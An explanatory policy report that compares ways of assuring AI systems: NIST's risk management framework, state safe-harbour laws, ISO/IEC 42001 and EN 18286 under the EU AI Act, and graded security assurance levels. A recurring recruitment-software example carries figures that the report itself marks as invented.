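| Map | Establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 18 | Determine and document risk tolerances (1.5) |
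| Measure | Tests and monitors the system for the risks found under Map | 22 | Monitor the system in production (2.4) |
| Manage | Decides which risks to treat first, and responds to failures | 13 | Be able to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use (2.4) |

Govern applies across the framework's other three functions. With Govern in place, most organisations would start with Map, which should give them enough information to decide initially whether to build or use the system. If they go ahead, they continue with Measure or Manage and repeat the process as the system and its surroundings change.

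An organisation can adapt the functions to a particular setting, such as hiring, by writing a profile. It can also write one profile of how it manages risk now and another of how it wants to manage it, then compare the two to find what is missing.

NIST's Generative AI Profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods), help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, leaks of personal data, and abusive imagery. The profile also covers risks that come from people, such as relying too much on a system's output. It suggests actions for each of the framework's four functions, focusing mainly on governance, tracing where content came from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents. NIST deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

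### One subcategory, from text to evidence

Measure 2.5 asks that the system "is demonstrated to be valid and reliable", and that the organisation document how far its results hold outside the conditions in which it developed the technology. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the online Playbook that accompanies the framework, turns this into suggested actions. Here is how the maker of the recruitment software might follow them. (The figures are invented.)

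The company first defines the conditions under which it will validate the software, such as English-language applications for warehouse jobs. It then has to show that the score measures what the company says it measures, which NIST calls construct validity. The Playbook gives "hireability" as an example of something nobody can observe directly, so a developer has to use a stand-in. The company compares the scores of 400 people its customers hired with their supervisors' ratings a year later and finds a correlation of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.39), so the score has a modest connection with job performance.

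Internal validity means that no other factor explains the result. Perhaps both the software and supervisors favour people who have worked for a well-known retailer. The company checks for this by comparing applicants with similar work histories. External validity means that the result holds elsewhere. When the company repeats the study on 150 people hired as care workers, the correlation falls to 0.08, and the confidence interval includes zero. The company documents that it has not shown the score to work for care jobs.

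To test reliability, the company submits the same applications in different file formats and checks whether the ranking changes. Finally, it sets up an alert for customers who use the software on jobs outside the validated range, logs each case and asks a person to review the results.

The company now has a validation report, a statement of the software's limits, a set of reliability tests, and a log with a procedure for responding to alerts. A customer could learn a lot from that file, but Measure 2.5 gives no standard for judging whether a correlation of 0.30 is good enough. A competitor whose software had a correlation of 0.10 could compile an equally complete file. The Playbook advises companies to define acceptable limits for performance and raises the question of how much drift from the original performance is acceptable, but it doesn't specify either amount.

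Measure 2.5 is also one of the more demanding subcategories. Six of the 13 in Measure 2, including those on security, privacy and fairness, call for an organisation only to examine something and document the result. If the company found that its software shortlisted men at twice the rate of equally qualified women, and recorded this accurately, it would have met the literal terms of Measure 2.11, on fairness. The company would then decide under Manage, based on its own priorities, whether to fix or withdraw the software.

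### What NIST left out

The framework sets no passing scores. NIST says human judgment should decide both the metrics and their exact thresholds. The framework also has no risk classes, so it doesn't rank the recruitment company's product as more dangerous than a spam filter.

The framework also does not assign an assessor. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors "and/or" internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, so an employee from another department could qualify. The framework provides no certificate, so a company's claim to follow it is at most a self-declaration.

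NIST has used levels elsewhere. Its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cybersecurity risk, is built around six functions that NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) gives as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. It also has four implementation tiers, which describe how rigorously an organisation governs and manages cybersecurity risk:

1. Partial: the organisation deals with risks case by case, with little awareness of them across the organisation.
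2. Risk Informed: management has approved the practices, but they may not be policy throughout the organisation.
3. Repeatable: the practices are formal policy, and the organisation applies and updates them consistently.
4. Adaptive: the organisation keeps adjusting its practices in response to experience and to changing threats.

These tiers don't measure how dangerous an organisation's work is, how thoroughly an outsider has checked it, or how well its systems resist attack. An organisation normally places itself in a tier, and a Tier 4 company can still be hacked. NIST doesn't expect every organisation to reach Tier 4, but it encourages them to move up when their risks or legal obligations are greater, or when the improvement is worth the cost. NIST's AI framework has no tiers, so customers can't mistake one for a security rating.

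An obvious objection is that no organisation can fail the framework, because each one chooses which subcategories to apply, sets its own limits and picks its own assessors. A careless company can therefore claim to use it, just as a careful one can. The Playbook is even looser, since NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as they like.

NIST responds that it meant the framework as a catalogue of outcomes, not a test, and designed it to work alongside any country's laws and for organisations of any size. It concedes that using the framework will not by itself create the accountability or incentives that good risk management needs, and it expects those to come from senior managers and existing law. If a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because severe harm is already happening or a catastrophe is possible, NIST says development and deployment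 should stop until the organisation can manage them, but the organisation decides when it has reached that point.

The omission of pass marks is easier to defend than the rest. NIST pointed out in 2023 that experts did not agree on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and in 2024 it still called the science of AI measurement and safety generally immature. A threshold chosen then would have been mostly arbitrary, even if it looked precise. That doesn't explain why NIST didn't press companies to publish the thresholds they set for themselves so that customers could compare them. NIST also released the framework without evidence that it makes AI more trustworthy, and left measuring this to later work with the AI community.

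Other bodies can supply some of the missing parts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has published a framework for its examiners that sets out illustrative risk tiers for banks' uses of AI and expectations for testing, internal audit and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). Bank examiners can already ask for the evidence, but most makers of recruitment software have no comparable examiners.

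### When a state rewards compliance

State legislatures have given NIST's guidance some legal force by offering a defence to companies that follow it. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that suffers a data breach can defend itself against certain claims by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, applies the idea to AI. It prohibits a few practices, such as developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company avoids liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

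This protection is narrower than the label "safe harbour" suggests. A company that follows the profile is protected only if it also found the violation itself, and a company that finds a violation through testing or a complaint has a defence under the Texas law without following any framework. The law's choice of the generative AI profile is also odd, because much of the software that could discriminate against people only scores or sorts them.

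Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, relied more heavily on NIST. It required organisations using high-risk systems to run a risk management programme and named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as guides to what was reasonable. A company that discovered and cured a violation could defend itself by showing that it otherwise complied with either one. In August 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. The current text may no longer include this defence, so a company hoping to use it would need to check.

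Laws like these make it possible again for a company to fail. If a company claims to have "substantially complied" with guidance that lets it choose what to do, a court may have to decide how much was enough, but only after somebody has brought a case, and without a threshold from NIST. A company's best protection is probably the kind of file described under Measure 2.5, with reasons for the limits it chose. Texas also ties its defence to the latest version of the profile, so NIST can change the defence by revising the profile, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

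### NIST's current work

Such a revision may be coming, since NIST is already revising the framework, according to the *Executive Summary* that opens the online edition. NIST had originally planned a formal review by 2028. It will update the Playbook after the framework. The White House's instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion would affect Govern 3, the category that covers those subjects. Its instruction on misinformation would affect "information integrity", one of the profile's 12 risks. Neither change would add a pass mark or an assessor.

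NIST is also extending the framework to new settings. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that it last updated in September 2026, lists a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and NIST's recent publications use it.)

Several other projects could eventually give assessors a firmer basis for their assessments. In one, NIST is drafting a standard on how to document datasets and models. It will submit the text to the committee that represents the United States in the ISO and IEC group on AI standards. If that group adopts it, NIST's voluntary guidance will be the basis of an international standard that assessors could check a company's documents against.

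In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks for public comments by 22 February on a draft about measuring uplift, which generally means how much access to AI improves what people can do. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes another project, a service launched in July that provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. The service comes closer to a performance grade than anything in the framework.

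In November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks and countermeasures for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions with limited supervision. The catalogue is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. Work on failures after release is at a similar stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the findings of a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The next steps include clarifying which duties fall on a model's developer, the company that deploys it and the user, which a certifier would need to know before deciding whose procedures to audit.

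The uplift draft comes from the part of NIST that tests advanced models. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny office without a permanent leader, whose staff reported to the White House and which had stopped publishing its research. About two weeks later, though, the center published the uplift draft.

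Much of the case for voluntary guidance rests on openness. NIST wrote its framework in public, and anyone can read and criticise it. The White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the text. While the test criteria are secret, a customer can't tell what a developer has shown by cooperating with the tests.

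### The White House accord

The administration has also asked the largest developers to bring in outside auditors, which NIST never asked of them. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force responsible for AI policy had adopted its charter.

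The accord at first had no deadlines, but on 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on them for four of its central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December each company must have an internal team that monitors the safety of its models and must have hired an external auditor to do the same. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company that misses the date faces no penalty.

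Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the January dates also cover reviews by company boards. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, adds that a plan for technical safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity is due by the end of December.

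The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Conformity assessment normally starts from a stated requirement, so until the standards arrive, an auditor can only check whether a company follows its own safety policies or apply criteria that the auditor has chosen.

NIST's framework could supply the headings for the January standards, since it already covers responsibilities, testing, monitoring and shutting systems down, but it could not supply the limits. If the standards only require each company to have a procedure for testing its models, all six could probably comply straight away. An auditor could find that a company had failed if the standards specified which dangerous abilities it must test for and what result must delay a release.

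## The case for certifying the organisation

The NIST framework lists what a careful organisation would do, but NIST does not check whether organisations do it. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, includes much of the same material in a form that an outside auditor can use, so a company can fail an audit against it.

One argument for certifying the organisation is that its products are hard to certify. A company may retrain its software every month, so a buyer can learn little about version 9 from a laboratory's tests of version 1. Customers may also use the software on data that nobody tested. Trained models are hard to inspect, and some give different answers to the same question. A company's habits usually change more slowly than its software. If the company reliably notices faults, traces their causes and corrects them, its customers have some protection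 even against faults nobody has anticipated. Auditing the company is also cheaper than testing every version of every product it sells.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the template that ISO uses for its other management standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

- Clause 4: decide which activities the management system covers and who has a stake in them.
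- Clause 5: have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- Clause 6: assess the risks, choose how to treat them, and plan how to assess the effects of AI systems on individuals and society.
- Clause 7: provide the staff, skills and documents.
- Clause 8: carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at intervals and after significant changes.
- Clause 9: monitor the results, run internal audits and report to management.
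- Clause 10: correct failures and remove their causes.

Annex A adds 38 controls, specific measures on subjects such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of AI systems. A company picks the controls it needs to address its own risks, compares them with Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing necessary, and writes a "statement of applicability" that justifies including or excluding each control.

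Suppose the company with the recruitment software buys its underlying model from another developer. It might exclude the control on recording where data came from, arguing that the developer chose the training data. One auditor might accept that reason and another might not. A competitor with the same certificate may have applied all 38 controls. A buyer can't see this difference from the certificate, so they should ask for the statement of applicability.

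The company also sets its own limits under the controls it does adopt. For the control on verification and validation, it defines its own test measures and the criteria for using them. As with NIST's Measure 2.5, the company decides how large a gap between men and women it will accept. The auditor checks whether the company did what it said it would do.

### How the audit works

Certifiers follow the 2015 rulebook for management-system audits, which divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to find out whether the management system works in practice. They might pick three complaints about the recruitment software and trace each one from the first email to the fix. The company must correct any major failure to meet the standard before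 it can get a certificate. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant it.

The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the management system. It carries out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. If a product changes monthly, about 12 versions may be released between visits.

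An auditor who knows management systems may know little about machine learning. ISO and the IEC addressed this in ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements the general rules for certifiers with requirements for those that certify AI management systems, including requirements on their auditors' competence in AI. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists it among the standards published in 2025.

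Some well-known companies were certified before those rules existed. Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, covering four of its AI services, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. The total number of certificate holders is hard to establish because each certifier keeps its own records.

### Why the certificate gives no presumption of conformity

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. The European Commission does not consider an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate enough to meet this requirement. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on standards, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match those of the system that the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

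The selectable controls are one obstacle, because a harmonised standard may not leave such choices to the provider's discretion, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article on the draft of that new standard. This restriction makes sense because authorities must presume that anyone who follows a harmonised standard complies with the law, so a provider can't be free to leave out the inconvenient parts.

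Under ISO 9001, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. The October 2025 draft of the new standard, EN 18286, instead defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, hiring software that unlawfully rejects older applicants has a quality defect, even if the employer using it is satisfied.

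The two standards also differ in what they cover. A company applying EN 18286 begins by listing the AI systems that fall under its quality management system, and it must keep evidence for each one. A buyer should therefore check that the product is on the list.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 against Article 17

Article 17 lists 13 things that a quality management system must include. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) compares six of them with the existing standards. The three writers work for BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification. The table gives their verdicts on ISO/IEC 42001 and adds the matching clauses from the October 2025 draft of EN 18286.

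| Required by Article 17 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (draft clause) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | No equivalent | 4.4 |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for processes, with selectable controls | 8.3 and 8.4 |
| Data management | Selectable controls | 8.5 |
| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | 9.4 |
| Reporting serious incidents | No equivalent | 9.5 |
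| Contact with authorities and notified bodies | No equivalent | 7.3 |

The verdict on incidents is slightly harsh, because Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on telling users about incidents. But a company can leave that control out if it justifies doing so, and the control doesn't cover reporting to a public authority, which the Act requires.

The difference is clearest in the row on monitoring. Suppose the recruitment software starts to rank women lower after an update. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company must evaluate how well its management system performs, and a good evaluation might well uncover the problem. Under EN 18286, the company must monitor the product itself after sale to check whether it still complies with the law. If the fault amounts to a serious incident, which includes a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, the company needs a procedure for reporting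 it.

EN 18286 is also more specific about evidence on rights. The draft's notes on verification suggest consulting people the system may affect, testing it in real conditions and asking independent experts to review it. Because these are only suggestions, a company could follow the standard without doing all of them.

Most of the work done for ISO/IEC 42001 carries over. Naderi and colleagues find high overlap on leadership, planning, staff, documents and improvement, but little on controls for individual products. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would keep its committees and policies and add files for each system.

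Makers of low-risk software can also use EN 18286, but a certificate would mean less. By Naderi and colleagues' count, about 47% of the clauses they analysed apply to such companies as written, 37% need reinterpreting, and 16% lose their content because these companies don't have the underlying legal duties. A certified spam-filter company would have shown good discipline, but not compliance with Article 17, which doesn't apply to it.

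Buyers should be wary of what certifiers tell them about the law. A slide on BSI's testing service in Naderi and colleagues' presentation says that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party conformity assessment. This is wrong because most providers of Annex III systems do the assessment themselves, and deployers as such have no duty to obtain one.

### How EN 18286 became a harmonised standard

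The Commission first asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN-CENELEC missed. The Commission updated the request in June 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025, but slides from the Council of the EU give it as August 2026. Most of the standards were not ready by either date.

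Smith gives two reasons for the delay. The committee, JTC 21, is one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation and works by consensus. The Commission also asked it to standardise things for which no established practice existed. An engineer writing a standard for lifts can draw on decades of agreed tests, but no comparable tests existed for human oversight of AI.

In October 2025 the standards bodies took emergency measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national members voted in favour of a draft at the public enquiry, the bodies could skip the formal vote that normally follows and would address comments in the next edition. This saves months, but a flaw raised during the enquiry could remain in a standard that already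 carries legal weight.

EN 18286 was the first to get through:

- 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026: public enquiry
- June 2026: approval by CEN and CENELEC
- July 2026: publication
- 14 October 2026: citation in the Official Journal, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274

The last date comes from Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, and marks the start of the presumption of conformity.

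EN 18286 has a narrower legal reach than CEN-CENELEC suggested in its publication announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, which said, "This standard changes everything." Every harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal has an annex that matches its clauses to the law, and in EN 18286 this is Annex ZA. The Commission asked for a standard covering Article 17. Some of that article's 13 elements refer to other parts of the Act, such as risk management under Article 9, monitoring under Article 72 and incident reporting under Article 73. EN 18286 therefore covers these subjects too, but only as procedures the company must have. It leaves the detailed requirements for the AI system itself, in Articles 9 to 15, to other standards.

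How those standards are developed is in dispute. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). A presumption of conformity makes it harder for authorities to act against a product, so people outside the committee have good reason to want to know who wrote the standards.

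### The standards still missing

By 21 October 2026, the European Parliament's researchers counted one cited standard, EN 18286, with the rest still in development. The table lists the main drafts as of July 2026, following Portail Qualité. (The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

| Subject | Article of the Act | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Datasets and bias | 10 | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 |
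| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

The entry for accuracy and robustness is unclear because the plans have shifted. Naderi and colleagues assign the subject to prEN 18229-2, but that number is used for transparency in the Luxembourg list. The list includes a draft on measuring the accuracy of computer vision, but this would not help the maker of software that reads job applications.

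By May 2026, at least three drafts had reached the enquiry stage: CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the logging part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the cybersecurity draft. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafters finished the risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope before the enquiry.

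The official target for the delayed standards was the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, is now forecast for publication on 12 January 2027, according to its catalogue entry. That date is plausible, judging by EN 18286, which was published about eight and a half months after its enquiry began and cited three months later. At the same pace, the drafts that entered enquiry in May 2026 would be cited around April 2027, more than seven months before the duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027. A draft that entered enquiry at the start of December 2026 would be cited in mid-November 2027, about two weeks before those duties begin.

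The Commission reviews each published standard against the Act and can still decline to cite it, so a company planning for December 2027 would be unwise to count on a complete set of cited standards.

### What a provider can prove in the meantime

The recruitment company can already adopt EN 18286 and rely on it for its quality management system. If an authority later objects to that system, the Commission believes the authority must prove that it does not conform. The company doesn't need a certificate for this, though it could pay for an audit to reassure its customers or to find mistakes before an authority does.

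The presumption may not extend to Article 17. The European Commission described it as covering Articles 9 to 15 in the preamble to its 2025 request for standards, and Smith wrote only that the new standard would "hopefully" confer one for Article 17. The Commission has since cited EN 18286, which suggests that it thinks the presumption does cover Article 17. If a court disagreed, a company that had followed the standard would still have good evidence that it complied with the article.

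The company has no such help in proving that its training data is suitable, its rankings are accurate enough or its human oversight works, so it has to build its own case for each requirement. Clause 4.4.3 of the draft EN 18286 allows for this by letting a provider use harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. CEN-CENELEC gives the example of a fall-detector maker that develops its own technical approach from a detailed risk assessment.

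For the recruitment software, the company could set a maximum gap between men and women, explain why it chose that figure, and test each version against it. An authority might accept the explanation, or it might decide that the limit was too loose, and the company could not point to a cited standard in its defence. Biometric providers also need a notified body in the meantime.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weaker evidence under the Act than compliance with EN 18286, but it does show that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages AI, which internal control under Annex VI does not require. Customers outside the EU may value the ISO/IEC certificate more because the standard is international.

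### Can a sound process produce a bad system?

The main objection to certifying organisations is that an organisation can hold its fairness reviews on schedule and still miss a biased ranking. EN 18286 makes this less likely by tying the work to particular products and to the law. But Naderi and colleagues stress that the standard is not a procedure for assessing a product, and an auditor using it alone could not say whether a two-point gap between men and women is acceptable.

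Defenders reply that certifying the product from a test is worse when the product keeps changing. Suppose a laboratory tests the recruitment software in January and correctly finds no unfair gap, and each monthly update then has an independent 5% chance of introducing one (these figures are invented). The chance that at least one of the next 12 updates introduces a gap is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%, so the January result is very weak evidence about the software in December.

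Suppose the company checks every update before release and catches 90% of such gaps. The chance that a gap reaches customers during the year then falls to about 6%, a large improvement that comes entirely from the company's process.

This reply depends on the company's check catching 90% of the gaps. If it catches only 30%, the chance that one gets through is about 35%, not much better than having no check. A company with a 90% catch rate and one with a 30% catch rate could both have a written procedure, trained staff and a complete log of tests, and both could pass the same audit. Buyers need to know how many faults the process catches, but neither standard requires the auditor to measure that. An auditor could estimate it by giving the company deliberately faulty versions and counting how many its tests flag, but would first need a threshold for what counts as a fault.

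A proposal in Galisai's (2026) white paper on European AI standards would help. General standards would set out the process and the kinds of evidence a company must produce, and separate profiles for each sector would set the thresholds. Galisai reasons that AI is usually one component of a larger system of people and technology, so a single threshold can't suit every use. A recruitment profile could set the largest acceptable gap, and a medical imaging profile could set how many tumours a program may miss.

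That seems the right direction, though it leaves the hardest decision to whoever writes the profiles. Galisai also describes current AI evaluation methods as immature, so early thresholds would probably need frequent revision. Until such profiles exist, certifying the organisation is most useful for products that change often and whose faults appear soon enough for the company to correct them. It gives the least protection where a single failure does irreversible harm, because a company can learn from a failure only after it happens.

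## The case for grading the depth of the check

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't normally show how many records the auditor sampled or how long the audit took. One auditor may spend two days at the company with the recruitment software and another may spend two months there, and both can report finding no major failure. Supporters of assurance levels want the certificate to show how deep and independent the check was, so readers know how much to rely on it.

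If a laboratory runs 300 randomly chosen applications through the software and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1%. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of tests.) If it runs 30,000 and finds none, the limit falls to about 0.01%. For customers who process a million applications a year, the first result is consistent with up to about 10,000 serious errors and the second with up to about 100, but a certificate that records only a pass would look the same in both cases.

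Running more tests can't rule out that the company gave the laboratory a specially prepared version of the system. If it did, even 30,000 clean results wouldn't show how the version customers use behaves. An assessor needs other evidence to rule this out, such as a comparison of the two versions, so a deeper check usually takes more access as well as more work.

### Seven levels for IT security

IT security evaluators have graded the depth of their checks since the 1990s under the Common Criteria. The current edition, Common Criteria (2022), has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A document called the security target lists the security functions to be evaluated. The evaluator gathers the evidence required at the chosen level and tries to break into the product. From EAL2 upwards, each level sets how capable an attacker the product must withstand.

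| Level | Name | Main evidence added at this level | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The product as sold, its manuals, and public reports of vulnerabilities | Not stated |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design documents and the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage and controls on the development environment | Basic |
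| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code, or its equivalent in hardware | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | A design in semi-formal notation, with a structure that is easier to analyse | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A formal description of the design, and independent confirmation of all the developer's tests | High |

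The last column shows why a higher level doesn't necessarily mean a safer product. EAL7 requires no more resistance to attack than EAL6, and EAL3 requires no more than EAL2. In each pair, the evaluator at the higher level has collected more evidence that the product meets the same requirement.

The security target, which lists the functions to be evaluated, matters too. TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* points out that the requirements for evidence are the same for every product at a given level, while the functions under evaluation differ. For example, one password manager might pass at EAL4 with a security target that covers only encrypting stored passwords. Another might pass at EAL2 with a target that also covers locking out anyone who guesses wrongly five times and detecting tampering. A buyer has better evidence about the first product, but the second may well protect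 passwords better.

The level still gives some information about the product. Evaluators test whether an EAL5 product can resist a moderately capable attacker and fail it if it cannot, but they do not run that test at EAL2. This information covers only the functions in the security target, and it is not evidence against a product that has never been evaluated.

None of the seven levels requires the developer to have a procedure for fixing flaws that people report after the sale. Developers often add one voluntarily, since the rules let them exceed a level's requirements but not drop any. An AI developer would need one even more, because its product may change every month.

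Evaluation costs rise steeply with the level. An evaluator can complete EAL1 cheaply and without the developer's help. EAL4 is the highest level a developer can probably afford for an existing product line. Above EAL4, the developer usually has to design the product with the evaluation in mind. EAL7 is practical only for products with a few tightly focused security functions.

The upper levels would be hard to apply to a trained model. From EAL5 upwards, an evaluator works from a structured description of how the product's parts produce its behaviour. Engineers can write one for the software around a model, but the model's own behaviour comes from training rather than part-by-part design. The Common Criteria also has three separate packages for products assembled from individually evaluated components, and these may be a more useful precedent. The recruitment company is in a similar position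 to the developers of those products because it builds on another developer's model.

### Three levels in EU law

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 has only three levels. Article 52, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, sets the least that an evaluator must do at each:

- **Basic:** review the technical documentation, in order to minimise known basic risks.
- **Substantial:** check that the product has no publicly known vulnerabilities and test that its security functions work, with attackers of limited skill and resources in mind.
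- **High:** do the same, and also attack the product to see whether it withstands people with significant skill and resources.

Where one of these checks doesn't suit the product, the evaluator must carry out an equivalent one.

The deeper the check, the more independent the assessor must be. A manufacturer may assess its own product only at the basic level, and only if the scheme allows it. Accredited certifiers normally issue certificates at the basic and substantial levels. At the high level, a national authority either issues the certificate itself or authorises a certifier to do so.

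The Cybersecurity Act also ties the assurance level to the risk of the intended use, measured by how likely an incident is and how much damage it would do. That puts the expensive checks where they are most useful. A "high" level therefore means both that the evaluator examined the product thoroughly and that the intended use is risky. A reader could easily think it also means the product is very secure.

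The EU has been slow to use the levels. Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* reported in January 2026 that the EU had formally adopted only one EU-wide scheme since 2019, while schemes for cloud services, 5G and digital identity had stalled. The adopted scheme, the EUCC, uses the Common Criteria, according to its preamble on EUR-Lex. Article 4, in Glama's copy, allows certificates only at the substantial and high levels.

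### When a security certificate counts under the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42*, a high-risk system is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements under Article 42(2) if it has a certificate or a manufacturer's statement of conformity under a Cybersecurity Act scheme. The scheme's references must have been published in the Official Journal, and the presumption applies only to the extent that the certificate or statement covers those requirements.

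A security certificate counts only toward the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, leaves the requirements on accuracy and robustness in place. If recruitment software had a security certificate, the provider would still have to show that its rankings of candidates were accurate enough.

Article 15 covers attacks specific to AI, such as planting misleading examples in the training data. A certificate based on access controls and encryption might not address these at all, in which case the provider would have to prove part of its compliance separately even within cybersecurity.

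Article 42(2) also sets no minimum level. On its wording, a manufacturer's own statement at the basic level carries the same presumption as a national authority's certificate at the high level, if both cover the same requirements. The EU therefore grades the depth of security checks but disregards the grades in the AI Act. This matters little for now, because manufacturers can't use self-assessment under the EUCC. It will matter more if the EU adopts a scheme with a basic level that suits AI products.

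The 2026 amendment added another route in Article 42(3) for AI systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements. If such a system meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law, it is "deemed" to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Using "deemed" instead of "presumed" may leave authorities less room to argue otherwise. Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act had already linked the two sets of requirements (Springlex, 2024).

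A security certificate could also help here. Under Article 27 of the Cyber Resilience Act (Springlex, 2024), products with a certificate or statement under the Cybersecurity Act are presumed to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. Standards to support the Cyber Resilience Act have begun to appear, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

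### The planned revision of the Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed to repeal and replace the Cybersecurity Act (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*). Article 42(2) of the AI Act refers to the existing act by number, so a repeal could in theory leave the AI Act citing a law that no longer exists.

That is unlikely to happen. When the EU replaces a law, it normally treats references to the old law as references to the new one. As of its latest entry on the proposal, from June 2026, the legislation tracker BILL lists no change to the AI Act among the proposal's effects. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* describes rules in the proposal for certificates at the "high" level, so that level would survive.

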